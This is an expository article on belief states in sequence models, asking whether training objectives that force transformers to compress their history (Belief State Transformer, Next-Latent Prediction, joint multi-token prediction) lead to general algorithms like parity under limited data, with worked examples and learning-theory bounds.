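# Do sequence models that compress their past into belief states learn general algorithms from limited data?

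## Belief states, shortcuts and limited data

Sequence models, including language models, read a series of inputs, such as the words of a sentence or the moves of a game, and predict what comes next. They can use their past inputs in broadly two ways. A model can keep a small summary, update it with each new input, and predict from the summary alone, or it can keep the whole history available and search it for each prediction. A belief state is a summary that keeps everything in the history that is useful for prediction. Some researchers think that a model that has to compress its past into a belief state is more likely to learn a general algorithm, meaning a procedure that stays correct on inputs unlike those in its training data. If so, the benefit should matter most when training examples are scarce.

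### Parity, solved two ways

The usual small example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. One solution needs only a single bit of memory, which starts at "even", flips at every 1 and stays the same at every 0. The same rule applies at every position, so it works on strings of any length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes parity as a two-state machine whose inputs either toggle a bit or do nothing.

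Another solution is a table with the answer for every possible string. The table has 1,024 rows for strings of 10 bits, about a million for 20 bits, and more than 10^30 for 100 bits. It is always right for the lengths it covers, but it has no answer for longer strings.

If the training set contains only strings of up to 20 bits, the flipping rule and the table agree on every one of them, so the training data alone can't determine which one a model learns. That depends on inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for all of a model's assumptions, including its architecture. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes a softer version, in which the model can still represent a wide range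 of solutions but training favours some of them. Both versions are relevant here, because an architecture can make a solution impossible to represent, and a training objective can make one solution easier to find than another that the network could also represent.

### What each kind of network carries forward

Most language models learn by next-token prediction. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Very different architectures can share this objective, and the relevant difference here is how each one accesses earlier tokens.

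A recurrent network carries a fixed-size vector h from step to step. At each step it takes a new input x(t) and computes h(t) = g(h(t−1), x(t)), always with the same function g. The vector h must hold any information about early inputs that will matter later. The one-bit solution to parity has this form.

A state-space model is a recurrent network whose update is linear in its state, which usually lets training process all positions of a sequence in parallel. Such a model can also compute parity by starting with the number 1, multiplying it by −1 at every 1 in the input, and reading off the sign. This requires negative multipliers, which some designs don't allow. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) changed a coefficient in their recurrent layers to allow them. A fixed-size state therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that a network can perform the right update.

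A transformer has no such bottleneck. At each position, its attention layers take a weighted mix of information from every earlier position, so its memory grows with the text. Merrill and colleagues report that a full attention layer stores 512 MiB for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while one of their recurrent layers stores about 1 MiB for a text of any length. However, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of tokens. To imitate the bit-flipping rule within a single pass, it would need one layer per symbol, so it cannot do this for long strings.

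Merrill and colleagues describe transformers as unable to represent state tracking robustly (state tracking means keeping a hidden state up to date through a series of changes, as when following a shuffled deck). Recurrent networks struggle to copy and recall because a bounded state cannot hold everything, so a preference for compression makes sense only for tasks whose history can be compressed. For example, attention can retrieve a telephone number that appeared 10,000 tokens ago, whereas a recurrent network must have kept it in its state all along, before anything indicated that it would be needed. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues that, in models that combine the two designs, the recurrent state does not work as an addressable memory at all. Such hybrids are now common and include Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear.

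### Belief states

The formal definition is short. Take any quantity b computed from the history up to the present step. It is a belief state if

P(whole future | b) = P(whole future | whole history).

Once b is known, the rest of the history adds no information about what comes next. In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) express the same condition as being able to sample continuations with the correct probabilities from the belief state alone. Statisticians call such a quantity a sufficient statistic. The term "belief state" comes from work on agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. Kaelbling et al. (1998) used the term to mean a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, which the agent revises after each action and observation.

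In a small example, a hidden source is in state A or state B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. After each symbol, it switches states with probability 0.1. An observer sees only the symbols and starts with belief 0.5 that the source is in state A.

The first symbol is a 1. By Bayes' rule, the belief in A rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Then the source may switch, so the belief for the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. A second 1 raises this probability to about 0.70.

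| Symbols seen | Belief in A after the last symbol | Belief in A for the next step | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.644 |
| 1, 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 1, 0 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0, 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The beliefs in A and B sum to 1, so one number is enough here, and the same two-step update turns each belief into the next. Some plausible summaries of the past lose information needed for prediction. A is the most likely state after one 1 and after two 1s, but the correct predictions differ, so recording only the most likely state is not enough. Counting the ones and zeros is not enough either, because the last two rows of the table contain the same symbols in a different order but have different correct predictions.

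A belief state must contain enough information to predict the whole future, not just the next symbol. This distinction makes no difference in the two-state example, where each belief gives a different probability for the next symbol, but in general it does. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) analyzes a source with three distinct belief states that all give the same next-token prediction. In an extreme case based on parity, a source emits random bits, stops with an end mark that is equally likely at every step, and then emits the parity of the string. Until the end mark arrives, the best prediction for the next token is the same for every sequence of bits. A model could therefore store nothing at the tenth bit and still predict the eleventh token as well as possible, even though a belief state at the tenth bit has to contain the parity so far.

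A transformer does not need to store anything before the end mark, because at the mark it can look back at all the bits and compute the parity. A recurrent network cannot look back, so its state must already hold the information it needs. Hu and colleagues proved more generally that a model can predict every next token perfectly even when the vector behind its prediction is not a belief state. Definitions in this literature do not always make this distinction. The sufficiency condition in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) covers only the next token, so in the end-mark example an empty state would satisfy it at every position before the mark.

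The definition also doesn't limit the size of a belief state. The complete history is trivially a belief state, and a transformer stores something close to it. People who propose that models should learn belief states nearly always mean small ones, ideally a minimal belief state, which keeps only what is needed to predict the future. While the random bits are arriving, the minimal belief state is one bit.

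### Misleading cues and length-bound methods

A shortcut is a solution that fits the training data and fails outside it. Researchers use the word for two rather different things, and they often switch from one meaning to the other when they argue about belief states.

The term "shortcut" more commonly refers to reliance on a misleading cue. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that recognises cows well but fails when shown one on a beach, because it learned to detect grass. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons in a dataset where each shape appeared only in certain corners of the image. The network learned to use location, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Testing on new data of the same kind cannot expose such a shortcut, because the cue still holds there.

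Text contains similar cues. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage in which someone moves a key from a drawer to a box, followed by a question about where the key is now. A model that relies on the familiar association between keys and drawers may fit many ordinary sentences without ever learning to update the key's location.

Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" differently, to mean a network that reproduces a step-by-step computation exactly, for sequences of a given length, using far fewer layers than there are steps. For parity, one transformer layer is enough. Attention adds up all the ones in parallel, and the rest of the layer maps the total to "even" or "odd". The count determines the parity, so the network isn't relying on a misleading cue. But it learns the mapping from count to parity from examples, so the mapping is reliable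 only for counts that appeared in training.

They trained transformers on random strings of 100 symbols, for parity and 18 other tasks of this type. Training covered at most a million of the at least 2^100 possible strings, too few to memorize a full table of answers, yet the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same length. On parity, the transformer's accuracy dropped as the share of ones moved away from the one half used in training, and dropped sharply on longer strings. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed perfect in both tests. When the team sorted the transformer's parity results by the number of ones in the string, the errors were on counts unfamiliar from training. This fits the counting explanation, though they did not examine the trained networks' internals to confirm it.

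The counting solution shows that a model can compute a good summary of the past without learning an update that it reuses at every step. Within the trained lengths, it produces the correct parity bit at every position, and that bit is the smallest state sufficient for predicting later parities. But the model computes each bit afresh from the whole string instead of updating the previous one. In parity, the reused update is what extends to longer strings, so a good summary may not be enough for the model to generalize to them.

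### What "limited data" means

Training is data-constrained when it is limited by the number of distinct examples rather than by computing power. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this setting for language models as a fixed number of unique tokens with unlimited computing power. A developer can train a larger model or make more passes over the same text, but cannot add new text. This setting is becoming more realistic. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the supply of web text grows by about 3% each year, while the computing power used for pre-training grows fourfold.

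*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, after which the gains fell quickly. But repetition doesn't rule out any more solutions. If a table and a general rule both fit a string the first time, they both fit it the tenth time, so the choice between them depends more on inductive bias as distinct examples get scarcer. Xu and colleagues proved a version of this in a toy model, where ordinary training on repeated data can reduce training error almost entirely by memorising details specific to each context. Their remedy was to also train on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which involves no belief state. Compression is one of several candidates for a bias that would favour the general rule.

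One measure of success is how many examples a model needs before it handles new inputs of the kind it trained on, such as strings of up to 20 bits. Another is whether it handles inputs of a different kind, such as strings of 40 bits, which researchers call length generalisation. A transformer that counts can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Most earlier work on state tracking looked at longer sequences. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a developer could answer failures on longer sequences by training on every length the model will meet, in which case the practical question becomes how many examples that takes. They found that transformers needed many more than recurrent networks.

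These experiments also differ greatly in scale. A scarce dataset may be a few dozen strings in a parity experiment, but for Xu and colleagues it was 100 million tokens of web text. A result at one scale is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### The hypothesis

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) give the clearest statement of the idea that compression leads to general algorithms in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They argue that because transformers can look up any past token, nothing pushes them to compress the history into a compact state with a consistent update rule, so they often learn complicated, task-specific shortcuts that fit the training data but generalise poorly. If this diagnosis is right, restoring the pressure to compress should help. Their proposed training objective, Next-Latent Prediction (NextLat), is meant to restore it without changing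 the transformer's architecture.

A theorem by Hu and colleagues gives some support to the claim that being able to look back at earlier tokens removes the pressure to form a belief state, but it shows only that a perfect next-token predictor can lack one. Whether trained transformers lack one is an empirical question, and *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* reports finding belief states in at least some cases.

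The other link, from missing compression to shortcuts, is harder to test because the LSTM that stayed perfect on parity differs from the transformer both in having a fixed-size state and in applying the same update repeatedly. Teoh and colleagues treat the compact state and the consistent rule as going together. Ebrahimi and colleagues emphasize the step-by-step update, and coined the term "induction bias" for it, after the induction step in a mathematical proof. They argue that a recurrent network does well because it must incorporate each input into its state as it arrives, which lets it apply what it learned at one length to every other. Parity cannot separate the effects of the state and the update, because its simplest general solution has both a tiny state and a repeated update.

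## Predictive states and the training objectives proved to produce them

In the two-state example, the belief is about hidden states that never appear in the training data. An objective that pushes a network towards a belief state is easier to design if we can describe that state using what the data contains.

### Describing a state by its predictions

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) describes a system's state by the probabilities of chosen future events, called tests. The systems it covers respond to actions, so a test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "press the button, see a light, press again, see no light". The test's prediction is the probability of those observations given those actions. For a source that only emits symbols, a test is a string that might come next. A list of test probabilities is a predictive state representation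 if one can compute the probability of every other test from it. *Descriptive History Representations* (Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the older kind of belief state, which requires specifying the hidden states in advance.

In the two-state example one test is enough, namely that the next symbol is a 1. If b is the belief in A for the next step, the probability q of a 1 is 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b), which simplifies to

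q = 0.2 + 0.6b.

Since b = (q − 0.2)/0.6, the two numbers carry the same information, and q is a belief state too. It also has its own update rule. After a 1, the new q is the old probability of two 1s in a row divided by the old probability of a single 1, and similarly for a 0. Working this through gives

after a 1: q becomes 0.9 − 0.128/q

after a 0: q becomes 0.1 + 0.128/(1 − q).

These rules reproduce the earlier predictions, such as 0.644 after a single 1, without mentioning A or B.

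Often the next observation alone is not enough. Littman and colleagues give an example with five positions in a row. One action, "float", moves the system one place left or right at random, or leaves it where it is if the move would take it past either end. The other action, "reset", sends it to the rightmost position and produces a 1 if it was already there and a 0 otherwise. Right after a reset, another reset is certain to produce a 1. The chance drops to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and keeps falling at every second float towards 0.2.

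Someone who knows only that this chance is now 0.5 can't tell whether it will be 0.5 or 0.375 after the next float. A second test, "float and then reset", distinguishes the two cases, because two successive values identify the place in the sequence. A record of the last k steps isn't enough for any fixed k, because a run of floats may be longer than k.

Littman and colleagues also proved that the list of tests never has to be longer than the number of hidden states. With n hidden states, each test has a row of n numbers, its probabilities starting from each state. At most n such rows can be linearly independent, so the row for any other test is a weighted sum of n or fewer chosen rows. The prediction for a test is its row averaged over the belief, so it is the same weighted sum of the predictions for the chosen tests. The two-state source reaches the limit, with q and 1 − q as its two predictions.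 For the five positions this construction gives five tests, and the two-test version works only with a nonlinear update.

Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*, proved that the tests can be chosen at random for a broad class of sources. If the state has p dimensions, the expected values of 2p + 1 random cosine functions of the next few observations identify it with probability one, as long as those observations are enough to distinguish the states.

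They then trained a recurrent network to predict such values for a moving worm, using a recording of fewer than 3,400 time steps with 41 measurements each. The version with three random functions, the fewest they tried, predicted best and did much better than a baseline that uses a window of recent observations. On four synthetic sources, the method only matched that baseline. The worm result is a hint that compression helps when data is limited, but it comes from a single animal.

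Littman and colleagues hoped that states tied to observable data would be easier to learn and would generalise better, but they left both claims to later work.

### Histories that share a future

Computational mechanics, which studies how random processes store information about their past, defines the same object more abstractly. In 1989 James Crutchfield and Karl Young grouped together all histories that give the same probabilities for everything that follows, and each group became known as a causal state. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi say that several fields invented essentially this idea independently, and they prefer the name "predictive state" because the groups need not involve cause and effect. The end-mark parity source has two causal states while its bits are arriving, one for even parity and one for odd.

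The causal state is also the minimal belief state, as Wang and Dai (2026) prove in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*. If a summary T is a belief state, the probabilities of all futures given T equal those given the whole history. These probabilities are the causal state, so the causal state can be calculated from T. Every belief state therefore contains at least as much information as the causal state, and may contain more.

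Wang and Dai point out that "minimal" here refers to the information in the representation, not its size. A network can spread the single number q over a thousand coordinates without adding any information.

### States that look only so far ahead

The current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, without any other information from the history. A causal state fixes the probability of every possible continuation, so updating it means discarding the continuations that don't begin with the observed symbol and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to one.

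A state that covers only the next few symbols may not contain enough information to compute the next state from it and the new symbol. Wang and Dai construct a source that emits a random bit A, then k fair bits independent of A, and then A again. After the first symbol, the next k symbols don't depend on A, so the minimal state for predicting them is the same for A = 0 and A = 1. One step later, the next k symbols include the repeat of A, so the new state must include A, but neither the old state nor the new symbol contains it. A longer horizon does not solve this in general, because for every horizon there is a source with a longer gap.

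This is a problem for training, since the usual objective looks ahead by one token.

### A three-bit example

Let x1 and x2 be fair random bits, and let x3 = x1 XOR x2, which is 1 if the first two bits differ and 0 if they match. The sequence is 000, 011, 101 or 110 with equal probability. After x1 = 0 the remaining bits are 00 or 11, and after x1 = 1 they are 01 or 10. A belief state after the first bit must therefore contain x1.

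A transformer's final layer outputs the hidden states h1 and h2 at the first two positions. A training objective forces h1 to be a belief state only if it penalises a model whose h1 is the same for x1 = 0 and x1 = 1.

Next-token prediction does not require h1 to contain x1. The model uses h1 only to predict x2, which is a fair coin whatever x1 is, so a constant h1 gives the best possible prediction. Predicting x3 exactly from h2 requires both x1 and x2, but attention can fetch x1 from the lower layers at the first position while the model computes h2. In a standard transformer, later positions read those lower layers and never the final output, h1.

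A recurrent network, which computes h2 from h1 and x2 alone, would have to guess x3 if h1 were constant.

Hu and colleagues prove their negative result on next-token prediction with an even simpler source, which emits either ACA or BCB. The middle symbol is always C, so the vectors after A and B can be the same as long as the vectors after AC and BC differ.

Predicting further ahead fixes that case, because a model that must predict the third symbol from the first position has to keep the first symbol. It doesn't fix the XOR case. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) describes the standard form of multi-token prediction, in which a separate output head predicts the token at each distance. All heads use the same shared vector, and none receives the tokens in between. For XOR, one head predicts x2 and another predicts x3, both from h1. Each target is equally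 likely to be 0 or 1 whatever x1 is, so a constant h1 again achieves the lowest possible loss.

Together, the heads give each of the four pairs (x2, x3) a probability of 1/4, although only two of the pairs can occur once x1 is known. No head learns how x2 and x3 are related. Hu and colleagues use this source, with letters instead of bits, to prove their second negative result, which applies even when the heads cover every future token.

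The negative results hold only for some sources. Plain next-token prediction is enough for others, such as the two-state source, because q determines everything else about the future.

### The Belief State Transformer

The Belief State Transformer has two encoders. The forward encoder turns a prefix into a vector F(prefix), and the backward encoder reads a suffix from the end of the sequence and turns it into a vector B(suffix). Two output heads receive only these two vectors. One predicts the token just after the prefix, and the other predicts the token just before the suffix. The original version trains on every prefix and suffix with at least one token between them, including empty prefixes and suffixes. To generate text, the model uses the encoding of an empty suffix and otherwise runs like an ordinary transformer.

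For the XOR source, if the prefix is x1 and the suffix is x3, the token between them is x2 = x1 XOR x3. B(x3) can supply only x3, so x1 has to come from F(x1). If F(0) = F(1), the heads can predict x2 no better than chance, and the loss is one bit per prediction. The heads cannot recover x1 through attention, because they have no access to the prefix tokens.

The theorem of Hu and colleagues generalises this. If the heads give the correct probabilities for every prefix and suffix, then F(prefix) is a belief state. The proof generates the future backwards. For a prefix s that ends at position t, in a sequence of length T, the rules of probability give

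P(x(t+1), …, x(T) | s) = P(x(T) | s) × P(x(T−1) | s, x(T)) × … × P(x(t+1) | s, x(t+2), …, x(T)).

Each factor is the probability of the token just before a known suffix. The previous-token head computes exactly this from F(s) and the encoding of the suffix. One can therefore sample the last token, then the one before it, and so on until the gap is filled, without looking at s again. This makes F(s) a belief state, and showing it does not require the next-token head. In the XOR example, one tosses a coin for x3 and then computes x2 from F(x1) and x3.

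Hu and colleagues correctly conclude that no other objective can put more relevant information into the vector, since a belief state already contains everything useful for prediction. But the same is true of any objective that produces a belief state. Theirs requires a lot of computation because it uses a second encoder and a number of prefix-suffix pairs that grows with the square of the sequence length.

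### Next-Latent Prediction

Teoh and colleagues reach the same guarantee with a transformer that reads only forwards. They also train a small network, the latent dynamics model, to predict the transformer's next hidden state h(t+1) from its current hidden state h(t) and the next token x(t+1). They prove that every hidden state is a belief state if the output head gives the correct next-token probabilities from each h(t) and the dynamics model gives the correct h(t+1) from h(t) and x(t+1).

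In the XOR example, suppose that x2 = 0. Since h2 has to predict x3, it must differ between x1 = 0 and x1 = 1. The transformer can compute h2 by attending to x1, but the dynamics model receives only h1 and x2. Since x2 is the same in both cases, the dynamics model can predict h2 only if h1 contains x1.

The general proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. At position T − 1 only x(T) remains to be predicted, and the first condition ensures that h(T−1) is enough to predict it. Suppose that h(t+1) is a belief state. From h(t), one can sample x(t+1) with the output head, compute h(t+1) by passing h(t) and x(t+1) to the dynamics model, and sample the rest of the sequence from h(t+1). So h(t) is also a belief state, and repeating this step extends the result back to the first token.

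Neither condition is enough alone. If every hidden state were the same constant vector, the second condition would hold because the dynamics model would be perfect, but the predictions would be useless. With only the first condition, h1 can lose x1, as described above.

A more general result underlies this proof. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi prove it for sources that never end, extending a 2001 result by Shalizi and Crutchfield. If a state predicts the next observation as well as the whole past does, and its next value depends only on its current value and the next observation, then it also predicts the whole future as well as the whole past does. Recurrent networks meet the second condition by construction, so one that predicts every next token perfectly carries a belief state without any special objective. NextLat can be seen as imposing that condition on a transformer during training.

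The restriction works only because the dynamics model has no access to earlier hidden states. Teoh and colleagues warn that if it could attend to all of them, it could look up whatever h(t) lacked, and the pressure to compress the past into h(t) would disappear. For larger models, they suggest letting it attend to a window of the last few hidden states. The theorem then applies to the window as a whole, and any single vector in it may not be a belief state.

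### Predicting several tokens jointly

In *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*, Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025) fix multi-token prediction more directly. Their model predicts x(t+2) from h(t) and the true x(t+1), then x(t+3) from h(t) and the two true tokens before it, and so on. A small attention layer combines h(t) with the supplied tokens and has no access to anything earlier. For the XOR source, the model has to predict x3 from h1 and x2, so h1 must contain x1.

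Supplying the true tokens isn't enough without this bottleneck. Ahn and colleagues note that the language model DeepSeek-V3 also learned to predict later tokens given the true tokens before them. However, its extra layers process the whole history again, so its hidden state doesn't have to store what those layers can look up.

The table compares the objectives on the XOR source.

| Objective | What the model must predict using h1 | Can h1 lose x1? |
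|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | x2 | Yes |
| Separate multi-token prediction | x2, and x3 without knowing x2 | Yes |
| Joint multi-token prediction | x2, and x3 given x2 | No |
| Belief State Transformer | x2 given x3 (F(x1) takes the place of h1) | No |
| NextLat | x2, and h2 given x2 | No |

Ahn and colleagues say that their method produces a "short-horizon belief state", but they don't define the term. Teoh and colleagues call a source k-observable if any two histories with the same joint probabilities for the next k tokens also have the same probabilities for the entire future. If a model perfectly predicts the next token and d further tokens jointly, its hidden state determines the joint probabilities of the next d + 1 tokens. When d + 1 is at least k, those probabilities determine the rest of the future, so the hidden state is a belief state.

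The two-state source is 1-observable, so ordinary next-token prediction (d = 0) is enough. The XOR source is 2-observable and needs d = 1. A source that repeats its first bit after 100 random bits, as in Wang and Dai's construction, needs d = 100.

The necessary horizon can be much shorter than the time the information has to be kept. In the parity source with an end mark, a bit may matter hundreds of steps later, but the mark might also come next, followed immediately by the parity. The joint probabilities of the next two tokens therefore already depend on the parity so far, so one extra token is enough. A long horizon is needed when the source guarantees that a piece of information will be irrelevant for a long stretch.

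Teoh and colleagues argue that k is often very large for long texts, which would make the condition impractical. Under the strict definition, k might be quite small, since almost anything in a text has a tiny chance of coming up again within a few words. But a model that drops the information needed to predict such rare events has only a slightly higher loss, so the practical concern seems right to that extent, even if k is small. NextLat avoids the condition because it ties each hidden state to the next one, and its theorem already holds when the dynamics model predicts a single step ahead.

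### What the theorems leave open

All three positive results assume a model that matches the true probabilities exactly. Trained networks only come close, and a network with small prediction errors can still have large gaps in its state. If a bit matters in one sequence out of a thousand, leaving it out of the state raises the average loss by at most 0.001 bits per sequence.

Training may also fail to find a solution that the network could represent. Hu and colleagues note that parity is known to be hard for gradient-based training, and that some researchers conjecture that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the string's length. Three-bit XOR is easy to learn, but a source that emits 50 random bits and then their parity, with no intermediate parities to learn from, may be hard.

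Limited data raises a different problem, because the theorems are about the source's true probabilities, not the training set. Suppose the training set consists of 1,000 random strings of 20 bits, each followed by its parity. About 97% of these strings differ from every other training string within their first 15 bits. A model that recognises a string by then can recall the remaining bits and the parity without computing the parity.

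The list of training strings that still match the bits so far is a belief state for the training set. It has a simple update, which is to remove the strings that don't match the next bit. A lookup table of this kind meets the conditions of the Belief State Transformer and NextLat theorems on every training example, yet it fails on new strings. Training with these objectives might still favour the parity rule over the table, but that would depend on inductive bias, which the theorems don't cover.

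The theorems also don't prove that the states are minimal. A vector that encodes the entire history satisfies all of them. In NextLat, the dynamics model would then just append each new token to the record. Hu et al. and Teoh et al. describe the resulting states as compact, but any compactness has to come from something else, such as a narrow hidden state, a small dynamics model or training's tendency to find simpler solutions. The width of the vector is a weak limit by itself. A vector of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 16,000 bits, enough in principle to store about 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

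After two bits from the XOR source, only x3 matters for the future, so a minimal state is the same after 00 as after 11. But a network may store x1 and x2 separately and still predict perfectly. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?*, call a set of hidden states with identical futures a "predictive fiber". They show that, under suitable smoothness conditions, one can erase at most d − k independent directions without changing any prediction, where d is the dimension of the hidden state and k that of the predictive state. A network can predict correctly without erasing any of these directions.

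NextLat somewhat discourages the transformer from keeping superfluous details. Any detail in the next hidden state must already be in the current one or in the new token, so the transformer can't keep retrieving such details from far back in the sequence, though it can still carry them forward from the start.

The objectives also differ in whether they guarantee an update rule, which computes the next vector from the current one. A minimal belief state always has such a rule, but a larger one may not, since its vector at one position can contain an irrelevant detail that the previous vector lacked. The theorem on the Belief State Transformer therefore doesn't guarantee an update rule. NextLat's theorem does require one, and its dynamics model is the same network at every position. But the hidden state may include the position, and the dynamics model may then apply a different rule at each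 position, so a model that satisfies the theorem up to position T can behave in any way at position T + 1.

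## Why a compressed state might lead to a general algorithm, and why it might not

The usual argument that compressed states should generalise comes from learning theory. Teoh and colleagues appeal to the principle that simpler explanations of the training data tend to generalise better, and illustrate it by comparing Ptolemy's convoluted Earth-centred astronomy with Copernicus's simpler Sun-centred model. A theorem from the 1980s makes this principle precise, but it supports a narrower claim than the one they need.

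### The simplicity bound

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, present the theorem in roughly this form. Before seeing any data, choose a code that writes rules as strings of bits. Suppose that a learner then finds a rule L bits long that gives the right answer on all of m independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

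(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

To prove the bound, we call a rule bad if its error rate is above some value ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are only 2^L rules of L bits, so the probability that any bad rule fits all the data is at most 2^L × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

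For parity on random ten-bit strings, with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the full table of answers takes 1,024 bits. This gives an error bound of about 0.71, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing. The two-state machine takes only seven bits: one for the starting state, four for the next state under each combination of state and input, and two for the answers. Even with ten bits, its error bound is about 0.01.

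These numbers are upper limits. A thousand random draws cover about 62% of the 1,024 possible strings, so a table that guesses the rest would be wrong about 19% of the time, which is well below its 71% limit but still much higher than the machine's guaranteed limit.

The argument can also apply to neural networks, which are far longer than ten bits, because it doesn't depend on counting parameters. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses a version that gives each rule a prior weight and counts a network with billions of parameters as simple if it compresses to a small file. This version also allows mistakes on the training data, and the error on new examples exceeds the training error by at most the square root of (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m), or about 0.07 for the ten-bit machine.

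The theorem works because few rules have short codes. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) raises this point against reading the theorem as a justification of simplicity itself. Someone could pick 1,024 bizarre tables in advance, number them with ten bits each, and get the same guarantee for any of them that fitted the data. A preference for short codes helps only if a rule close to the true one has a short code.

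### A small state can have a long update rule

In this bound, L is the length of the whole procedure, and the size of the state doesn't appear. The two are related because a machine with few states has few possible update rules, as long as it uses the same rule at every step. But the number of possible rules grows quickly. Liu and colleagues count n^(nk) possible update rules for a machine with n states and k input symbols, so specifying one takes nk log2 n bits. The figures below give the total number of bits for two input symbols, including those needed to specify the starting state and the answers.

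| Number of states | Bits to store the state | Bits to describe an arbitrary machine | Error bound from 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.008 |
| 16 | 4 | 148 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 6 | 838 | 0.58 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 21,514 | None (above 1) |

A ten-bit state is tiny for a neural network, but it allows far more update rules than 1,000 examples could distinguish. Some machines with 1,024 states have short descriptions, such as a counter that adds up its inputs and returns to zero after 1,023. These are easy to learn from few examples because their rules are short, not because their state is small, since the arbitrary machines in the last row have a state of the same size. A short rule can also have a large state. For example, the rule "append each new symbol to a list" has the entire history as its state.

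Reusing the update also matters. Suppose a machine has a one-bit state but a separate update rule for each of 100 steps. At four bits per step, its description takes 403 bits, and the bound rises from 0.008 to 0.28. The machine also has no rule for step 101. This supports Ebrahimi and colleagues' emphasis on the repeated update more than an emphasis on compact states. NextLat also reuses its update, but its loss has no term for the length of the update's description.

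### Nothing in the bound covers longer inputs

The proof assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Without this assumption, a machine that is right on every training example can still fail on new ones. In ten-bit parity, for example, a second two-state machine starts at "even" and flips at every 0 instead of every 1. A ten-bit string with k ones has 10 − k zeros, and these two numbers are either both even or both odd. The machine is therefore right on all 1,024 ten-bit strings, but it is wrong on every 11-bit string because one of the two numbers is then even and the other odd.

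Like the correct machine, this one has a one-bit state, a seven-bit description and an update that it reuses at every step, so compression gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Training on strings of several lengths would rule out the wrong machine, so more varied data would solve the problem in this case.

The counting shortcut also does well by this measure. For ten-bit strings, its table from the number of ones to "even" or "odd" has 11 entries, so it takes 11 bits plus a few to specify the counting, and its bound is about 0.01, nearly the same as the machine's. The difference grows with length. For 100-bit strings, the table needs 101 bits and the bound is about 0.07, while the machine still needs seven bits. A strong preference for short descriptions would therefore favor the general algorithm more when the training sequences are long, but the theorem would still guarantee nothing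 about sequences longer than those.

### How a transformer avoids going step by step

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with about log2 T layers can reproduce any finite-state machine on sequences of up to T symbols. It does this by combining the effects of several symbols without first computing the state they act on.

Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, in places 1, 2 and 3. Move "12" swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, and move "23" swaps those in places 2 and 3. We can write each move as a list of where the ball ends up from each starting place. Move 12 is (2, 1, 3), because a ball in place 1 goes to 2, a ball in place 2 goes to 1, and a ball in place 3 stays. We can combine two lists into one by looking up each result of the first in the second. The grouping doesn't change the final list, so with eight moves we can combine the first four, combine the last four, and then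 combine the two results.

Suppose the moves are 12, 23, 12, 23, 23, 12, 12, 12. Each position starts with the list for its own move. In the first layer, every position fetches the list from one position back and combines it with its own. In the second layer it fetches from two positions back, and in the third from four back. At position 8 this gives:

| After layer | Moves covered | End places for balls starting in 1, 2, 3 |
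|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 1 | 7–8 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 3, 1, 2 |

In the last row, position 8 fetches the combined effect of moves 1–4 from position 4, which also happens to be (2, 3, 1). A ball that starts in place 1 is in place 2 after the first four moves and in place 3 after all eight. Following the ball move by move also ends at place 3.

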